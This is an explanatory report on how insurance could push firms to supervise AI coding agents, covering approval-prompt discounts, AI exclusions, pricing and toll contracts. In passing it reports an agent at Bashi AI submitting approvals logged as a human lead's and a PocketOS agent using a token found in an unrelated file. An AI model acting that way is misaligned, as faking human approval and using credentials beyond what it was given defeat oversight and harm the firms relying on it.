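Firms can take on this kind of liability voluntarily. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026) models a professional firm that promises to pay its client a fixed sum if an AI error gets through. The expected cost of the promise is the chance that the AI fails, times the chance that the client can prove it, times the share of failures the firm's staff miss, times the sum promised. If the AI fails in 1% of jobs, the client can always prove it, and the promise is $100,000, a firm whose staff catch 90% of failures expects to pay $100 per job, while one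 whose staff catch 13.6% expects to pay $864. The careful firm can therefore afford a promise that would wipe out the profits of a firm whose staff just click "approve", so clients can tell the two apart without inspecting approval records.

Bauer doesn't test this theoretical model on real firms. It applies better to a consultancy that delivers finished work than to a company using agents on its own systems, where the people at risk may have no contract in which to demand a promise. A promise is also worth only what the client can collect, so a firm with $50,000 can't credibly promise $100,000 without an insurer, however good its staff are.

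## Can insurers make firms keep closer control?

Insurers could give firms a reason to supervise their AI agents more closely by charging less to firms that do or refusing to cover those that don't. So far, insurers have mostly been deciding which AI losses to cover.

### How insurance changes the incentive to take care

People tend to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. In an earlier example, a company had about one $100,000 agent accident a year, so a control that prevented these accidents was worth up to $100,000 a year. Suppose the company pays the first $10,000 of each loss, called the deductible, and an insurer pays the rest, charging the same premium whatever the company does. The control is then worth only $10,000 a year to the company.

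*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists ways insurers can counter moral hazard: raising deductibles, basing premiums on each customer's risk, monitoring customers, requiring certain safeguards, and refusing claims from customers who broke the terms. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these efforts outweigh the moral hazard. Trout expects this to happen mainly with catastrophic risks, and much less with small ones.

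Insurance can also help where liability fails. The freelancer with $18,000 in assets had little reason to prevent a $1 million loss, because bankruptcy capped what they could lose. If clients insisted on insurance, the insurer would have far more of that $1 million at stake and could set the premium accordingly.

### When a discount pays for tighter approval

Suppose a firm pays $60,000 a year to insure against agent accidents, and the insurer expects to pay out $40,000 in claims. The firm's 20 developers each run one 200-call job a day in bypass mode, 230 days a year. The insurer offers the firm a 25% discount, worth $15,000, if the developers go back to approving actions.

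Approving every action means answering about 32 prompts per job. At 10 seconds a prompt and $90 an hour for the user's time, that costs $8 a job, or $36,800 a year, even if the agents never sit idle. The insurer's discount covers less than half of that cost.

If they approve only deployments, deletions and similar actions, they might get two prompts per job. Spending a minute checking each one would cost $3 a job, or $13,800 a year, so the firm would be $1,200 better off with the discount.

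The discount also has to benefit the insurer. Suppose those two actions carry all the risk and a one-minute check catches 90% of the harmful ones. Expected claims then fall by $36,000, more than twice the discount. But if the developers click through the prompts and catch only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, expected claims fall by $5,440 and the insurer loses about $9,600 on the offer. The insurer therefore needs to know whether the prompts are on and whether the developers read them.

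The discount also goes to the firm, not to the developers who do the checking. Individual developers are rarely the policyholders, except for freelancers with their own professional cover. An insurer can influence employees only through their employer, for example by asking the firm to lock their settings.

### What insurers cover and exclude

According to *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026), insurers used to cover many AI losses simply because their policies didn't mention AI, which coverage lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), whose standard forms most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

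The broadest exclusion, form CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. A narrower one, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, such as libel. The definition of generative AI in Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* lists code as something such a system can create, so coding agents fall within it.

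These forms probably matter less for a deleted database than for code that later injures someone or damages a building, because general liability insurance mainly covers physical harm. A software company whose mistake costs a client money would normally rely on professional liability insurance. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that exclusions are spreading in professional liability policies too.

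Several insurers have written their own exclusions. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) names W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance, and reports that US regulators have approved over 80% of such exclusion forms. Approval only lets an insurer use a form, so the approval rate doesn't measure how many policies contain one.

Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policy wording instead of excluding AI, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). QBE, for example, says it still covers losses when an AI-related event leads to a conventional cyber incident. But most cyber policies are written for security events such as unauthorised access, and an agent can do a lot of damage with access that the company gave it.

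At DataTalks.Club, for example, there was no intruder, because the owner had agreed to the command that deleted the database. The PocketOS case, which Salangsang (2026) discusses in *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?*, is less clear. It had no outside attacker either, but the agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Claims Journal lists Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL, whose policies cover risks such as poor model performance and false output. Trout and colleagues report that such policies have limits of up to $50 million but are expensive, in short supply and often narrow.

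When an insurer excludes AI risk, the firm bears the whole loss, which should make it more careful, but only if it knows about the exclusion. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk, says in Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover*, that many companies have lost cover without realising it. The insurer also has no financial reason to help the firm reduce a risk it has excluded.

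### Do insurers ask about approval settings?

No insurer appears to have published an application form or price schedule that mentions bypass mode, sandboxes or agents' logs. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers ask about similar details, such as whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, what it can access, how much human oversight it has, and how often people override it. Employees of QBE and other insurers contributed to the report, but its questions are only proposals. The lead author works for Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the market the report recommends.

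Questionnaires would be weak evidence anyway. Trout and colleagues note that customers often answer them incorrectly, by mistake or on purpose, and that the answers describe one moment in the year. A company could truthfully report that its developers approve their agents' actions, and a developer could leave Manual mode with a keystroke later that day.

Monitoring would catch firms that skip required human checks. Trout and colleagues want AI companies and cloud providers to share data with insurers, including records of how often an agent takes high-impact actions and whether the required checks take place. Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to go further by monitoring a company's agents, blocking bad actions and insuring the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). This arrangement is promising because Harbor would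 pay when its own monitoring missed something.

Even complete logs can't show whether anyone read an approval prompt. At Bashi AI, an agent submitted approvals that the logs attributed to the technical lead. An insurer could learn more by planting fake dangerous requests and measuring the share that employees catch, and could then base the premium on that share.

### The precedent of multi-factor authentication

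Multi-factor authentication requires users to give a second proof of identity, such as a code on their phone, as well as a password. Cyber insurers came to treat it as a minimum requirement, and Trout and colleagues report that insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for strong security that includes it.

The change came slowly because, while insurers were competing hard for customers, few could insist on better security without losing business to a less demanding rival. Ransomware attacks then drove up claims and premiums in 2020 and 2021. Trout and colleagues think earlier requirements might have limited the increase, and they expect insurers of AI agents to face the same problem.

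It is less clear how much the requirements reduced losses. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses, compared with 250% across the economy. The gap is encouraging, but businesses that buy insurance may have been more careful from the start, and insurers turn away some of the riskiest applicants.

They also point out that the best quarter of cyber insurers pay out a much smaller share of their premiums in claims than the market does. But they ranked the insurers by that same share, so a gap would appear even if the insurers differed only in luck. None of this evidence compares the same firms before and after an insurer required multi-factor authentication. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers reduce harm by improving security.

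In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that its customer, International Control Services, had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication on a questionnaire. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. A firm that wrongly claims to supervise its AI agents could likewise lose its cover after an accident.

Multi-factor authentication is also easier to require than careful approval. Once a company turns it on, employees can't log in without it, whether or not they are paying attention. Sandboxes, narrowly limited credentials and separate backups work in much the same way, so we expect insurers to require these before they require anyone to read approval prompts.

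### Why agents are hard to price

Insurers have few past claims from agent accidents, and the ones they have go out of date quickly. Trout and colleagues write that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. Last year's claims therefore involve weaker models doing shorter tasks.

A shared model can also make many customers fail at once, and three companies supply over 80% of the models that businesses use through an API, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays about $1 million a year and very rarely more than $2 million. If instead there is a 1% chance each year that one faulty model update hits all 1,000 firms, the average is still $1 million, but in a bad year the insurer owes $100 million. Signing up more firms doesn't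 reduce this risk.

They suggest excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model. That would protect the insurer but could leave firms with little cover, since model mistakes contributed to more than half of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected. It would also lead to disputes whenever a model's mistake and a user's loose settings both contributed to an accident.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes setting premiums from logs of what an agent does and what it could damage. Xu and colleagues point out that an accurate premium only moves the loss to someone else. To prevent losses, their system sends an action to a person or a sandbox when the expected saving in claims is greater than the cost of doing so. This is essentially the same rule as for when a user should check. In a test on 1,000 real coding logs, the system cut the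 average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%.

The researchers calculated those losses with their own formulas, not from insurance claims. Their risk score was also only modestly accurate, ranking a riskier run above a safer one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers conclude that insurers can price coverage for an agent with a defined role and limited permissions but not for an unrestricted one, which would rule out coverage for many agents in bypass mode.

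### Charging for each risky action

*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes a contract that charges a toll for each action with outside effects, such as a refund. The toll depends on how much riskier the action is than a safe alternative named in the contract. A spending limit can force the agent to choose something safer or ask a person. The firm would pay for each risk as it takes it, rather than at the next renewal.

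Chen considers five ways a firm might cheat:

| What the firm might do | How the contract responds |
|---|---|
| Split an action into smaller ones | Bases the toll on the running total |
| Pick the safe alternative after seeing the toll | Fixes the alternative in advance |
| Spread actions across new sessions or accounts | Adds up everything under the same owner |
| Use a model whose malformed requests never reach the toll | Sends them to a person and charges a fee |
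| Declare a more reliable model than it uses | Compares the agent's behaviour with the declared model and fines a mismatch |

In one example, a firm's agent issues $1,000 in refunds, and the toll is 50 cents for every dollar above $100 in a session. The firm pays nothing if the agent issues $100 in each of ten sessions. Chen's contract adds up the refunds across sessions and charges 50 cents on every dollar, or $500.

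To deter a false declaration, including one about approval settings, the fine must be at least the gain from lying divided by the chance of getting caught. In the discount example, a firm that claimed the $15,000 but skipped the checks would save $13,800. If the insurer had a 30% chance of noticing, the fine would have to be at least $46,000. If monitoring raised that chance to 95%, a fine of about $14,500 would be enough.

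Chen proves that honesty serves the firm better than any of these five tricks, provided that every profitable lie has some chance of being detected and the firm keeps the same model throughout the contract. The second condition suits coding agents poorly, because their users can change models mid-job. The proof also doesn't cover a firm that lets another agent answer requests meant for a person, which is close to what happened at Bashi AI. Chen also stresses that a contract that is hard to cheat doesn't necessarily make the agent safe.

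### Insuring a promise to the client

Bauer asks what happens when an insurer backs a firm's promise to pay its client if an AI error gets through. In the earlier example, a $100,000 promise cost a careful firm $100 a job on average and a careless one $864. That $764 difference lets clients tell the firms apart.

An insurer could let both firms promise $1 million by covering 90% of it. If it charged them the same premium, each firm's own share would still be $100,000 and their expected costs would still differ by only $764, so the larger promise would be no better evidence of which firm is careful. If the insurer audited both firms and charged each for its own risk, the difference would grow to about $7,640.

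Without an audit, insurance also gives the firm less reason to keep its staff good at catching errors. If they caught more, the firm would keep only a tenth of the savings, and the insurer would get the rest.

In Bauer's model, an insurer acting alone never pays for the audit, because the audit costs money and can stop the insurer from overcharging careful firms to make up for careless ones. Firms and their clients would benefit, so they would have to pay for the audit or insist on it. This conclusion may be too pessimistic, because the insurer's way of setting premiums is fixed in the model. A competitor that could identify careful firms would have good reason to audit them and charge them less. Some cyber insurers already pay to scan their customers' systems continuously.

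The model has only two kinds of firm, careful and careless, and one standard promise that each can make or decline. Bauer chose the model's numbers for illustration and had in mind professional services such as auditing and translation.
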